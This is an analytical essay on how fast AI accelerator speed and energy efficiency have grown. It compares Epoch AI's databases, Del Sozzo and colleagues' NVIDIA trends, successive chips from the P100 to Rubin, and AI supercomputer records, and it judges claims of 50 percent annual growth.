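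From the C870 in 2007 to the B200 in 2024, FP32 speed grew 61 percent a year counting TF32 and 37 percent without it. Efficiency grew only about 24 percent a year without TF32. These are crude comparisons of two chips, but the gap between 61 and 37 percent is far too wide to be explained by the choice of chips. The study's 51.4 percent for FP32, which looks like the best support for the 50 percent claim about speed, depends on counting TF32.

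FP64 speed is a partial check on these estimates, because the precision stayed at 64 bits throughout. It grew only about 40 percent a year even on chips with many FP64 cores, although NVIDIA added FP64 to the tensor cores of its main datacenter chips in 2020. That is close to the 39 percent for FP16 without the jump and the 37 percent for true FP32. The three estimates are not independent, because they come from overlapping sets of chips. But they suggest that NVIDIA's top chips gained somewhere near 40 percent a year in speed, and that growth beyond that came from lower precision and the one-time introduction of tensor cores.

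### The case for pooling ordinary and tensor cores

Del Sozzo and colleagues use a single trend line for ordinary and tensor cores because the two compete for space on the same chip. NVIDIA can add more of one only by giving up some of the other, as in the B300, which has few FP64 cores. Tracking ordinary cores alone would show a slowdown even if NVIDIA had just shifted chip space to the cores customers wanted. Using a 2023 dataset of 47 machine-learning chips, including Google's TPUs, Epoch AI fits the two kinds of core separately and finds much slower growth.

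The argument for pooling seems right for the past, because AI developers moved their work to tensor cores and got the speedup. A developer who replaced a 2015 card with a 2017 one cared how fast the new card multiplied matrices, not which unit did it.

The argument does not apply to forecasts, and the authors don't claim that it does. They doubt that growth will continue at the rates they measured, because many of the gains came from techniques that may soon yield less, such as lowering precision and combining several pieces of silicon in one package.

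## Databases that mix many kinds of AI hardware

Studies that cover more than NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs report slower growth. Epoch AI's estimates run from about 20 to 36 percent a year for speed and from 26 to 40 percent for energy efficiency.

The variety of hardware explains little of the difference. Epoch AI fits separate trends for ordinary cores and tensor cores, so its growth rates leave out most of the jump in speed from one to the other. Del Sozzo and colleagues put both kinds of core on a single trend line and found that 16-bit speed grew 62 percent a year. Doing the same with Epoch AI's list of chips gives 55 to 61 percent.

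### FP32 trends up to 2023

Epoch AI's 2023 study used two datasets. One covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 that researchers commonly used in notable machine-learning experiments. The other covers 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and builds on data that Sun and colleagues published in 2019. Most of those GPUs are rarely used to train AI models. The table gives Epoch AI's doubling times and the growth rates they imply.

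| Quantity | 47 machine-learning accelerators | 1,948 general GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 speed | 2.3 years (35% a year) | 2.3 years (35%) |
| FP32 speed per watt | 3.0 years (26%) | 2.7 years (29%) |
| FP32 speed per dollar | 2.1 years (39%) | 2.5 years (32%) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 years (19%) | 3.6 years (21%) |

FP32 speed grew at almost the same rate in both datasets, although the machine-learning chips were faster than the typical GPU of their time, partly because researchers choose the most powerful hardware they can get. For these chips, the 90 percent interval for growth in speed is roughly 31 to 39 percent a year, well below 50 percent.

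If speed grew 35 percent a year and efficiency grew 26 percent, power per chip rose about 7 percent a year. That is close to the 8.6 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's top GPUs, so the two studies' estimates differ much less for power than for speed.

The study gives no growth rate for FP16 on tensor cores because it had speeds for only eight such chips. Instead, it compares number formats on the same chip and finds that tensor cores in FP16 were on average about 8 times as fast as ordinary cores in FP32, and about 15 times as fast on the H100. Epoch AI calls its estimate of this speedup very speculative.

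The FP32 trend leaves out the gain from switching to tensor cores. At 35 percent a year, speed rises about 50-fold in 13 years. A developer who also moved from FP32 to tensor cores during that time gained another factor of 8, for a total of about 400-fold, or roughly 59 percent a year.

### The current database

The list has since grown into a public database of over 180 accelerators. Epoch AI includes a chip if someone used it to train a notable model, if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly designed it for that purpose. Most of the specifications come from data sheets. The database includes chips from AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon, Meta, Huawei and several smaller Chinese companies, along with NVIDIA gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. It does not include CPUs.

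Using this database, Epoch AI reports that 16-bit speed has grown 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. It publishes the underlying speeds and release dates, and a log-linear fit to the 84 entries for FP16, from the P100 (April 2016) to the Blackwell Ultra (August 2025), also gives 36 percent.

The same check on the 124 entries for FP32 gives 28 percent a year, the figure Del Sozzo and colleagues quote for Epoch AI. This is lower than the 35 percent of 2023, partly because the designers of some newer AI chips put little silicon into FP32. FP32 speed has therefore become a poor measure of what an AI chip can do. Meta's MTIA v2 of 2024, for example, reaches only 2.8 TFLOPS in FP32, less than an NVIDIA K20X from 2012, but 180 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix units.

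The FP16 list mixes ordinary-core and tensor-core speeds. Epoch AI keeps tensor-core speeds in a separate list, but eight chips have the same speed in both. The FP16 entry for the H100 is its ordinary-core speed of 130 TFLOPS, while the entry for the B200 is its tensor-core speed of 2,200 TFLOPS. This makes the B200 look 17 times as fast as the H100, although its tensor cores are only about 2.2 times as fast as the H100's.

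Most of these eight chips are recent, so they steepen the trend. Without them, the fitted growth rate falls from 36 to 27 percent a year. Two AMD chips, the MI325X and MI308X, probably have the same problem, since their listed FP16 speeds are about eight times their FP32 speeds. Leaving them out as well lowers the rate to 22 percent.

This helps explain the lowest published rate. When Epoch AI introduced the database, it put growth in the "raw number of operations per second" at about 20 percent a year, and added that tensor cores and lower-precision formats had provided further improvements. The figure therefore excludes both, and it is close to the 22 percent for FP16 on ordinary cores. A forecast for AI training based on it would leave out tensor cores, which do most of the computation.

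Epoch AI updated the database in November 2026, according to *AI chips*, an index of its work on the subject. The latest analyses listed there mainly cover total computing capacity, imports and sales, and do not replace the 36 percent estimate.

### Two rates for energy efficiency

Epoch AI has published two different rates for growth in energy efficiency. Its 2023 study found 26 percent a year. In October 2024, it put the rate at 40 percent a year for "leading" GPUs and TPUs, a doubling every two years. *AI energy use*, a more recent Epoch AI overview, still gives roughly 40 percent.

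The 26 percent estimate is an average trend for FP32 across 43 chips, while the 40 percent estimate is for the best chips. The two probably also count operations differently, since Epoch AI's examples are in FP16 on tensor cores.

The number format could account for nearly all of the gap. In the 2023 data, the most efficient chip in FP32 was NVIDIA's L40, at 302 GFLOPS per watt. The H100, released within a month of the L40 in 2022, reaches about 1,410 in FP16 on its tensor cores, or 4.7 times as much. At 26 percent a year, efficiency rises 16-fold in twelve years. Switching from FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores during that time would raise the total increase to 75-fold, or 43 percent a year.

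If this explanation is right, the 40 percent rate, like Del Sozzo and colleagues' 55 percent, includes part of a one-time gain, so it is too high as a forecast.

Combining the 40 percent with the 36 percent for speed would also be a mistake, because the two rates cover different chips. Together they imply that power per chip fell about 3 percent a year (1.36 / 1.40 = 0.97), when it rose. The most efficient chips are often not the fastest. Meta's MTIA, for example, was one of the most efficient accelerators in 2024, at up to 2,100 GFLOPS per watt, but it has less than a fifth of the H100's speed.

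### GPUs of every class

One of the lowest rates for speed comes from *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), a study of generative AI's effect on productivity by the economists Martin Baily, David Byrne and two co-authors. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the study found that the speed of NVIDIA and AMD GPUs grew 23 percent a year on average, while prices fell 1 percent a year.

Their data came from TechPowerUp, an online database of laptop, desktop, workstation and datacenter GPUs. They used FP32 speed on ordinary cores and left out tensor cores and AMD's equivalent. This is a reasonable way to measure what GPU buyers in general get for their money, but it is a poor guide to AI datacenters, because laptop GPUs have to stay within a small power budget and AI developers rarely use ordinary FP32 cores for their main work.

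### Why the 16-bit estimates differ

The largest disagreement is over 16-bit speed, with estimates of 36 and 62 percent growth a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues say the estimates differ because Epoch AI includes many other devices, which gives seldom-used chips too much weight, and because it separates ordinary cores from tensor cores.

To test these reasons one at a time, the table shows log-linear fits to different parts of Epoch AI's published list. Epoch AI rounds the speeds to two digits, which has little effect on the results.

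| Speeds included | Entries | First year | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 list as published | 84 | 2016 | 36% |
| Tensor cores only, all makers | 59 | 2017 | 33% |
| Tensor cores only, NVIDIA | 37 | 2017 | 35% |
| Tensor cores only, NVIDIA's top chips | 5 | 2017 | 49% |
| Tensor cores, plus ordinary cores of 2016 chips | 70 | 2016 | 50% |
| Tensor cores, plus ordinary cores of all chips before 2017 | 89 | 2008 | 61% |
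| Every chip at its fastest listed 16-bit speed | 136 | 2008 | 55% |

#### Makers

Other companies' chips barely affect the rate. Tensor-core speed grew 35 percent a year across NVIDIA's chips and 33 percent across all makers'.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' comparison of chipmakers supports the same conclusion. In 2017, NVIDIA's best datacenter GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in FP16. By 2025, AMD's best was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's, though with a 27 percent higher TDP. AMD's top chips therefore gained speed faster than NVIDIA's, so including them should, if anything, raise the growth rate.

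#### Separate or pooled cores

Pooling tensor cores and ordinary cores makes a much larger difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues use tensor-core figures for chips that have tensor cores and ordinary-core figures for older chips. Applying that rule to Epoch AI's mixed list gives growth of 61 percent a year, almost exactly their result.

That fit leaves out chips released since 2017 that have no tensor-core speed in the list. Including them at their fastest listed speed, or at their FP32 speed if the list has nothing else, lowers the rate to 55 percent. This is probably a little too low, because the list is missing tensor-core speeds for some chips that have tensor cores, such as NVIDIA's Titan V, which has 640.

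Pooling and the longer record therefore account for 19 to 25 of the 26 percentage points between the two published estimates. The choice of devices accounts for at most 7.

#### Start date

Pooling different kinds of hardware matters only if the data include chips from before tensor cores. Data that start in 2017 leave out the jump in speed that tensor cores brought, and show growth of 33 percent a year. Adding just eleven chips from 2016 raises this to 50 percent, because the V100 of 2017 was about six times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as the P100 of 2016. Data going back to 2008 show growth of 61 percent a year.

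The 50 percent in the middle is a coincidence. It comes from slower growth plus one large jump near the start, so it is not evidence of a steady rate.

#### Best chips or average chips

Progress is faster than average for a buyer who always wants the fastest chip. The tensor-core speed of NVIDIA's top datacenter chips since 2017 (the V100, A100, H100, B200 and B300) grew 49 percent a year, compared with 35 percent for all of NVIDIA's chips in the list. The rate is the same if the series stops at the H100, before NVIDIA began joining two large pieces of silicon in one package.

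The average grew more slowly because the mix of products changed. Nine of the NVIDIA entries for 2017 and 2018 are versions of the V100, the top chip at the time. By 2023 the list includes the H20, which NVIDIA designed mainly to comply with US export rules, and small chips such as the L4, which at 120 TFLOPS is no faster than a V100. A trend line through all the entries therefore partly reflects NVIDIA's decision to sell a wider range of chips.

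Del Sozzo and colleagues found a gap of only six percentage points between top chips and all chips. Their record is twice as long and includes small chips from earlier years, such as the M4 and P4, so a change in the product range affects it less.

The 49 percent figure is the best evidence in the database for 50 percent growth in speed, because neither the number format nor the kind of core changed. It is also higher than the 39 percent that remained after the rough correction for the jump in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data. But it is based on five chips over eight years, and it doesn't measure growth in efficiency, because the power of the top chips also rose.

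### The case for each approach

Epoch AI's separate trends are better for forecasting because they mostly leave out the one-time move to tensor cores. Their wider range of makers is also useful now that many AI developers use other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Google TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had as much computing power as two million H100s.

The weakness is that every chip counts equally. The S4000 from the Chinese company Moore Threads influences the trend as much as the H100, which developers have bought in far larger numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues are right to object, though weighting each chip by sales would be better than both this approach and theirs.

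For the average AI chip, the 33 percent annual growth in 16-bit tensor-core speed is a better forecast than either headline rate, though chips vary so much that its 90 percent range is roughly 24 to 42 percent. The 62 percent headline rate includes a jump that chip makers cannot repeat. The 36 percent rate happens to be close to 33 percent, but it mixes ordinary-core speeds for some chips with tensor-core speeds for others. For NVIDIA's top chips, 40 to 50 percent a year seems about right.

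### The rates compared with 50 percent

The table lists the main rates from the specification data. "Supports" means the rate is close to 50 percent or higher, and "contradicts" means it is clearly lower.

| Source | What grew | Growth per year | 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | | | |
| Epoch AI | Raw operations, without gains from tensor cores or lower precision | about 20% | Contradicts |
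| Baily and colleagues | FP32, GPUs of every class | 23% | Contradicts |
| Epoch AI, current list | FP32, ordinary cores | 28% | Contradicts |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32, both datasets | 35% | Contradicts |
| Epoch AI | FP16, mostly ordinary cores | 36% | Contradicts |
| Fit to Epoch AI's list | 16-bit tensor cores, all makers | 33% | Contradicts |
| Fit to Epoch AI's list | 16-bit tensor cores, five top NVIDIA chips | 49% | Supports |
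| Fit to Epoch AI's list | 16-bit, ordinary and tensor cores pooled | 55–61% | Supports, but includes the jump |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP32, including TF32 | 51% | Supports, but includes the jump |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16, ordinary and tensor cores pooled | 62% | Supports, but includes the jump |
| **Energy efficiency** | | | |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32, machine-learning accelerators | 26% | Contradicts |
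| Epoch AI, 2023 | FP32, general GPUs | 29% | Contradicts |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | 40% | Contradicts |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP32, including TF32 | about 45% | Slightly below |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | FP16, ordinary and tensor cores pooled | about 55% | Supports, but includes the jump |

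## Comparisons of successive chips: where the gains came from

NVIDIA introduced tensor cores in 2017. From then until 2025, the 16-bit speed of its top chip grew about 44 percent a year, but 16-bit energy efficiency grew only about 22 percent, because power per chip nearly quadrupled. An analyst can get 50 percent a year for efficiency only by comparing 16-bit arithmetic on the 2017 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the newest chips.

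Comparing a few chips is cruder than fitting a trend line to a hundred, but it can show what produced most of the gain, because the makers publish enough about each chip.

### Seven chips side by side

All speeds in the table are dense, in TFLOPS. A die is a single piece of silicon.

| | P100 | V100 | A100 | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
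| Manufacturing process | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | N3P |
| Transistors (billions) | 15.3 | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TDP (watts) | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,300 |
| FP16 speed | 21 | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | about 4,000 |
| FP8 speed | – | – | – | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 | about 17,500 |
| FP4 speed | – | – | – | – | 9,000 | 14,000 | 35,000 |
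| FP16 speed per watt | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 1.74 |
| FP8 speed per watt | – | – | – | 2.83 | 4.50 | 4.09 | 7.6 |
| FP4 speed per watt | – | – | – | – | 9.0 | 12.7 | 15.2 |

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures all seven chips. Its 4N and 4NP processes are closely related variants of its 5 nm generation. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* lists Rubin's process as N3P, which belongs to the 3 nm generation.

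The figure for Rubin's FP4 speed comes from NVIDIA. The figures for its power and other speeds come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), which puts the chip's FP16 speed at about 1.6 times Blackwell's and its FP8 speed at about 3.5 times Blackwell's.

The B200 and B300 columns describe the versions for eight-GPU servers. The versions for NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks are slightly faster and draw more power. NVIDIA lists them at up to 1,200 watts for Blackwell and 1,400 for Blackwell Ultra, both with 5,000 TFLOPS in FP8. That implies 2,500 in FP16, which is why Epoch AI's list has the B300 at 2,500 TFLOPS instead of 2,250. The Rubin column describes a rack version, so it is fairest to compare it with the rack versions of Blackwell.

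Rubin's FP16 speed is the least certain number in the table. Chu and colleagues report 40 percent more processing blocks than Blackwell and a 25 percent faster clock, which together should make Rubin 1.75 times as fast, not 1.6. Even at that speed, Rubin at full power would do less 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the 1,200-watt Blackwell.

### Growth from one chip to the next

The next table divides each step in FP16 speed into added power and better efficiency. The last row uses the 1,200-watt Blackwell.

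| Step | Speed | Power | Efficiency | Efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 (1 year) | × 5.9 | × 1.0 | × 5.9 | +490% |
| V100 to A100 (3 years) | × 2.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.9 | +23% |
| A100 to H100 (2 years) | × 3.2 | × 1.75 | × 1.8 | +35% |
| H100 to B200 (2 years) | × 2.3 | × 1.4 | × 1.6 | +26% |
| B200 to B300 (1 year) | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 0.9 | −9% |
| Blackwell to Rubin (2 years) | × 1.6 | × 1.9 | × 0.8 | −9% |

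After the V100, no step from one chip to the next improved 16-bit efficiency by as much as 50 percent a year, and efficiency fell in the last two steps. At 2,300 watts, Rubin does only 23 percent more 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the H100 did four years earlier.

The decline is even clearer on the ordinary cores. NVIDIA gives their FP32 speed as 67 TFLOPS for Hopper (the H100's generation), 80 for Blackwell and 130 for Rubin. At 700, 1,200 and 2,300 watts, that is 96, 67 and 57 GFLOPS per watt. Efficiency fell because NVIDIA has given the chip space and power to other units, above all to tensor cores for FP8 and FP4.

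### Growth since 2016 and 2017

The choice of first chip, last chip and number format changes the annual rate a great deal.

| First chip | Last chip | Speed per year | Efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 in FP16 | B300 in FP16 | 68% | 45% |
| V100 in FP16 | B200 in FP16 | 51% | 27% |
| V100 in FP16 | B300 in FP16 | 44% | 22% |
| V100 in FP16 | B300 in FP8 | 57% | 33% |
| V100 in FP16 | B300 in FP4 | 80% | 53% |
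| V100 in FP16 | Rubin in FP16 | 47% | 17% |
| V100 in FP16 | Rubin in FP8 | 73% | 38% |
| V100 in FP16 | Rubin in FP4 | 87% | 49% |

Starting in 2016 instead of 2017 adds about 24 percentage points to both 16-bit rates, because the 2016 chip, the P100, had no tensor cores. The jump from adding tensor cores also raised the fitted trends in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, and here it happens within a single year.

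The V100 was released in June 2017 and the B300 in August 2025, slightly over eight years later. Using these exact dates lowers annual growth in speed from 44 percent to 43 and leaves growth in efficiency at 22 percent. Using the 1,400-watt version of the B300 gives 45 percent for speed and 20 percent for efficiency.

The record since 2017 supports growth of close to 50 percent a year in speed, measured in one number format and on one kind of core. It supports 50 percent a year for efficiency only if FP4 operations count the same as FP16 operations. Counting FP8 operations that way gives 33 to 38 percent.

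Google's TPUs offer a check on the speed figure. They have had matrix units from the start, so they had no jump like the one from the P100 to the V100. In Epoch AI's list, 16-bit speed rises from 45 TFLOPS for the TPU v2 of 2017 to 280 for the v4 of 2021 and 920 for the v6e of 2024. Growth to the v6e was 54 percent a year from the v2 and 49 percent a year from the v4, a little faster than the growth for NVIDIA's chips.

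These rates depend heavily on where the series ends, though. If it stops five months earlier, at the v5p with 460 TFLOPS, growth from the v4 drops to 21 percent a year. The list has no power figures, so it can't be used to test the efficiency claim. Google has also released a newer TPU since.

### Where the speed came from

The V100 has 640 tensor cores, and so does NVIDIA's full Blackwell Ultra design. What changed is how much each core does. A V100 tensor core performs 64 multiply-add operations per cycle in FP16, and a Blackwell one performs 1,024. The peak speeds follow from these numbers:

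V100: 640 cores × 64 × 2 operations × 1.53 billion cycles per second = 125 TFLOPS

Blackwell: 640 cores × 1,024 × 2 operations × 1.90 billion cycles per second = 2,490 TFLOPS

From the V100 to Blackwell, the cores became 16 times as wide and the clock 1.24 times as fast, for a gain of about 20 times. Wider cores need more transistors, and Blackwell has 9.9 times as many. Its second die accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of 4.9 comes almost entirely from smaller transistors, because the V100's die was already close to the largest size that chipmaking equipment can print. The remaining factor of 1.6 in core width comes from more arithmetic per transistor, which NVIDIA achieved by devoting more of the chip to tensor cores.

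The second die added speed but not efficiency. Per die, 16-bit speed grew only 32 percent a year from the V100 to the B300.

NVIDIA has wavered over what counts as one GPU. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, noted that the company planned to count each die as a GPU from Rubin onwards, but according to Chu and colleagues, it went back to counting packages in December 2025. Under either count, a forecaster should not expect a second die to bring another doubling at the same price and power.

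Much of the gain in speed came from added power. From the V100 to the B300, TDP rose from 300 to 1,100 watts, or 18 percent a year. That is about twice the 8.6 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted to the whole period since 2007. Extending the comparison to Rubin raises the growth rate to 25 percent. The 18-fold gain in 16-bit speed by 2025 is the product of a 3.7-fold increase in power and a 4.9-fold improvement in efficiency.

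Data sheets do not show how much of that 4.9 came from the manufacturing process and how much from design. The step from the H100 to Blackwell gives a hint, because their manufacturing processes, 4N and 4NP, are very similar. FP16 efficiency still rose by 47 to 59 percent, depending on the version, so design must account for most of that gain.

Rubin's gains came from a different mix of changes. Chu and colleagues attribute its 3.5-fold gain in dense FP4 speed to three of them: 224 processing blocks instead of 160, a clock of 2.38 instead of 1.90 billion cycles per second, and tensor cores twice as wide. The doubled width applies only to FP8 and FP4. Without it, speed would have risen 1.75-fold, with 1.6 times as many transistors and 1.9 times the power.

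### Huang's law

The published speeds allow a rough division of the thousandfold gain from 2016 to 2024 behind Huang's law. (Its starting figure of 19 TFLOPS belongs to a slightly slower version of the P100 than the one in the table of chips.)

| Change | Gain | Speed afterwards (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| P100 in FP16 | | 19 |
| More and faster ordinary cores in the V100 | × 1.6 | 31 |
| Tensor cores in the V100 | × 4 | 125 |
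| Denser and faster silicon, one Blackwell die | × 10 | 1,250 |
| Second die | × 2 | 2,500 |
| FP4 instead of FP16 | × 4 | 10,000 |
| Sparsity | × 2 | 20,000 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues call the resulting figure of 138 percent a year inflated, since it is nearly double the growth they find. They object that it mixes number formats, does not account for what is lost by using a shorter format, and is based on a narrow set of recent chips.

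Both the number formats and the choice of chips seem to affect the growth rates in the table. Without sparsity and FP4, growth falls from 138 to 84 percent a year. The remaining difference from their figure of 69 percent comes mainly from starting the comparison in 2016, one year before tensor cores, and ending it eight years later. Huang's law also doesn't account for power, which quadrupled from 300 to 1,200 watts, so efficiency rose about 260-fold, not a thousandfold.

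Sparsity is the hardest gain to justify including in the calculation. To use it, developers had to set half of a network's weights to zero and retrain, and Chu and colleagues say few did because accuracy suffered. NVIDIA now designs its chips with this in mind, and Blackwell Ultra raised dense FP4 speed by half but left sparse speed unchanged.

For Rubin, NVIDIA advertises 50,000 TFLOPS for FP4 inference, 43 percent above the dense figure of 35,000, but no longer labels the higher figure as sparse. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described the feature behind it as skipping zeros that are already in the data, with no loss of accuracy. In July, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, described a Rubin feature that keeps two of every four values and zeroes the rest while the model runs. They pointed out that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data for it.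 Until it does, 35,000 is the safer figure.

Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, gave his own breakdown of a thousandfold gain in a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference. His period is ten years, from the K20X of 2012 to the H100 of 2022, and he measured the speed of a single chip running trained AI models. He split the gain into four factors:

- shorter number formats, from FP32 down to 8 bits: 16 times
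- more complex instructions, including those for tensor cores: 12.5 times
- better manufacturing processes, from 28 nm to 5 nm: 2.5 times
- sparsity: 2 times

The gain from smaller number formats is larger than the fourfold cut in bits because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. Complex instructions help because each one starts more arithmetic for the same overhead.

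Dally's figures also show that better manufacturing raised speed by only about 10 percent a year. Better processes and instructions together multiplied speed by 31, or 41 percent a year. Power rose from 235 watts to 700 over the same period, so efficiency improved by about 27 percent a year. As a senior NVIDIA scientist, Dally had no reason to play down the company's design work, so his split may give that work too much credit. Even so, the efficiency figure is close to the 22 to 27 percent for the V100's successors in FP16.

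### Whether shorter formats count as progress

A good reply to Del Sozzo and colleagues' objection is that developers care about what a model can do, not how many bits the chip uses to compute it. If a model works as well in FP4 as in FP16, the developer gets more useful arithmetic from each watt.

FP4 sounds too crude for this, since four bits allow only sixteen patterns. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, works by sharing information between numbers. NVIDIA describes two levels of scaling:

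1. The software divides the numbers into blocks of 16.
2. Each block gets a scale factor in FP8, which adjusts the few available values to the size of the numbers in that block.
3. A further scale factor in FP32 covers the whole array.

The FP8 scale factor adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 takes up about 4.5 bits rather than 4. NVIDIA reports that accuracy is often within about 1 percent of FP8, but this is a claim about its own format, and some models may do worse.

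For inference, which means running a trained model, companies already use these formats. In July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave published speed tests of Rubin and Blackwell with the language model DeepSeek R1, and Ibarra and colleagues report that both systems ran in NVFP4. (They had not verified the results independently.)

Training is more demanding because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, nevertheless trained its V3 model of December 2024 with most of the matrix multiplication in FP8. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in FP4, with some sensitive layers kept in 16 bits, and got accuracy close to that of an FP8 version. This is decent evidence that FP4 training can work, but one model of modest size does not show that developers of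 the largest models can rely on it.

The reply therefore seems right for past inference and partly right for training. A developer who moved from FP16 on a V100 to FP4 on a B300 got 53 percent more peak arithmetic per watt each year. Moving only to FP8 gave 33 percent, and staying with FP16 gave 22 percent.

The gain from shorter formats depends on the chip as well as the number of bits. On the B200, FP4 is four times as fast as FP16, which matches the usual doubling each time the bits are halved. On the B300 it is 6.2 times as fast, and on Rubin almost nine times. NVIDIA has been moving chip space to the shorter formats, so part of their speed gain now comes from space that could have made FP16 faster.

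Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia also reduced the B300's performance in FP6 and the 8-bit integer format INT8 to increase its FP4 speed.

Chu and colleagues read Rubin's design as a bet that most training and inference will move to FP8 and FP4. If they are right, 16-bit efficiency will become as poor a guide to AI chips as FP32 speed on ordinary cores is now. A forecaster would then need the growth rate within a short format, once the one-time gain from switching to it is over. (How much further formats can shrink is a separate question.)

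### Growth within FP8

FP8 is the best format for such a test, because the H100, Blackwell and Rubin all support it. According to gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic*, SemiAnalysis found that dense FP8 speed per watt rose about 47 percent from Hopper to Blackwell and nearly 83 percent from Blackwell to Rubin. This is a second-hand report, but the published specifications reproduce both numbers:

- H100: 1,979 TFLOPS ÷ 700 W = 2.83 TFLOPS per watt
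- Blackwell: 5,000 ÷ 1,200 = 4.17, a gain of 47 percent
- Rubin: 17,500 ÷ 2,300 = 7.61, a gain of 83 percent

The gains sound larger than 50 percent a year because each covers a whole chip generation. If generations are two years apart, the gains are 21 and 35 percent a year, or an average of 28 percent a year from 2022 to 2026. The average rises to 35 percent a year if the period is instead the 3.3 years from the H100's release in September 2022 to Rubin's detailed announcement in January 2026.

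gu-log takes the rise from 47 to 83 percent as a sign that progress is speeding up. The evidence for this is thin. With the 1,000-watt B200 in the middle instead of the 1,200-watt version, the two gains become 59 and 69 percent, and most of the apparent acceleration disappears. Rubin also had the benefit of a new manufacturing process, which Blackwell did not, and of a doubling in tensor-core width that NVIDIA limited to FP8 and FP4.

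Rubin's power setting affects the result more. Customers can choose any limit up to 2,300 watts, and NVIDIA considers 1,800 watts the most efficient setting. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA claims the chip can reach the same peak clock at 1,800 watts as at 2,300. If so, Rubin delivers 9.7 TFLOPS per watt in FP8 at 1,800 watts, and efficiency growth since the H100 rises to 36 percent a year.

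That is probably too generous. Chu and colleagues also say that the higher setting gives somewhat more performance, so a chip limited to 1,800 watts cannot always hold its peak speed. The comparison is also uneven because owners can lower the power limits of older chips too, and several large operators have done so to get more work from each watt.

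## Records of deployed supercomputers and chip sales

In the largest AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025, speed per chip grew about 60 percent a year and energy efficiency about 34 percent. Unlike trends fitted to lists of products, these rates depend on which chips developers installed, so a chip that hardly anyone bought has little effect on them.

### Leading AI supercomputers

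*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 machines found through company announcements, TOP500 entries and automated web searches. Each machine had to use AI chips, stand on a single campus and, when it began operating, have at least 1 percent of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer. The paper's trends are based on the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest in 16-bit arithmetic when they began operating.

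| Quantity | Growth factor per year | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total 16-bit speed | 2.5 | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| 16-bit speed per chip | 1.6 | 1.5–1.7 |
| Power | 2.0 | 1.6–2.2 |
| 16-bit speed per watt | 1.34 | 1.25–1.43 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9 | 1.8–2.1 |

A machine's speed is the sum of its chips' peak speeds for dense computation. Growth in total speed came about equally from using more chips and from using faster ones.

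Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100 chips, was the leading supercomputer in January 2019. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by the company xAI, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, and each was 7.9 times as fast, so it was 57 times as fast overall.

The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes at least a fifth of the H100s that NVIDIA had made by the end of 2024 but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, so it is mostly evidence about NVIDIA's chips.

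### Estimated site power

Owners had published power figures for only 15 percent of the machines. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues used a formula:

site power = TDP per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The 2.03 allows for processors, network switches and other equipment, and comes from the specifications of an NVIDIA server with H100s. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the total power a datacenter draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. It accounts for cooling and for losses in power conversion. For Colossus in 2025, the formula gives:

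700 W × 200,000 × 2.03 × 1.10 = 313 megawatts

Each chip at Colossus accounts for 1,563 watts of the site's power, so the supercomputer reaches about 630 GFLOPS per watt, less than half the 1,410 of the H100 alone.

Because the formula starts from TDP, the efficiency trend mostly reflects how quickly operators adopted chips with better efficiency on their data sheets, not how much power the machines consumed. The fixed multiplier of 2.03 cancels out of the growth rate, but PUE has a small effect because Pilz and colleagues assumed that it fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025. That decline adds 1.7 percent a year, which leaves about 32 percent for the hardware.

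The multiplier may be too high for older machines. Pilz and colleagues list Summit at 13 megawatts, but their formula would give about 20. If other early machines also drew less power than the formula assumes, they were more efficient than estimated, and efficiency has grown more slowly than 34 percent a year since then. Pilz and colleagues compared their estimates with the published figures and found a correlation of 0.97. This is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the machines differ so much in size that the correlation would be high even if many of the estimates were off by half.

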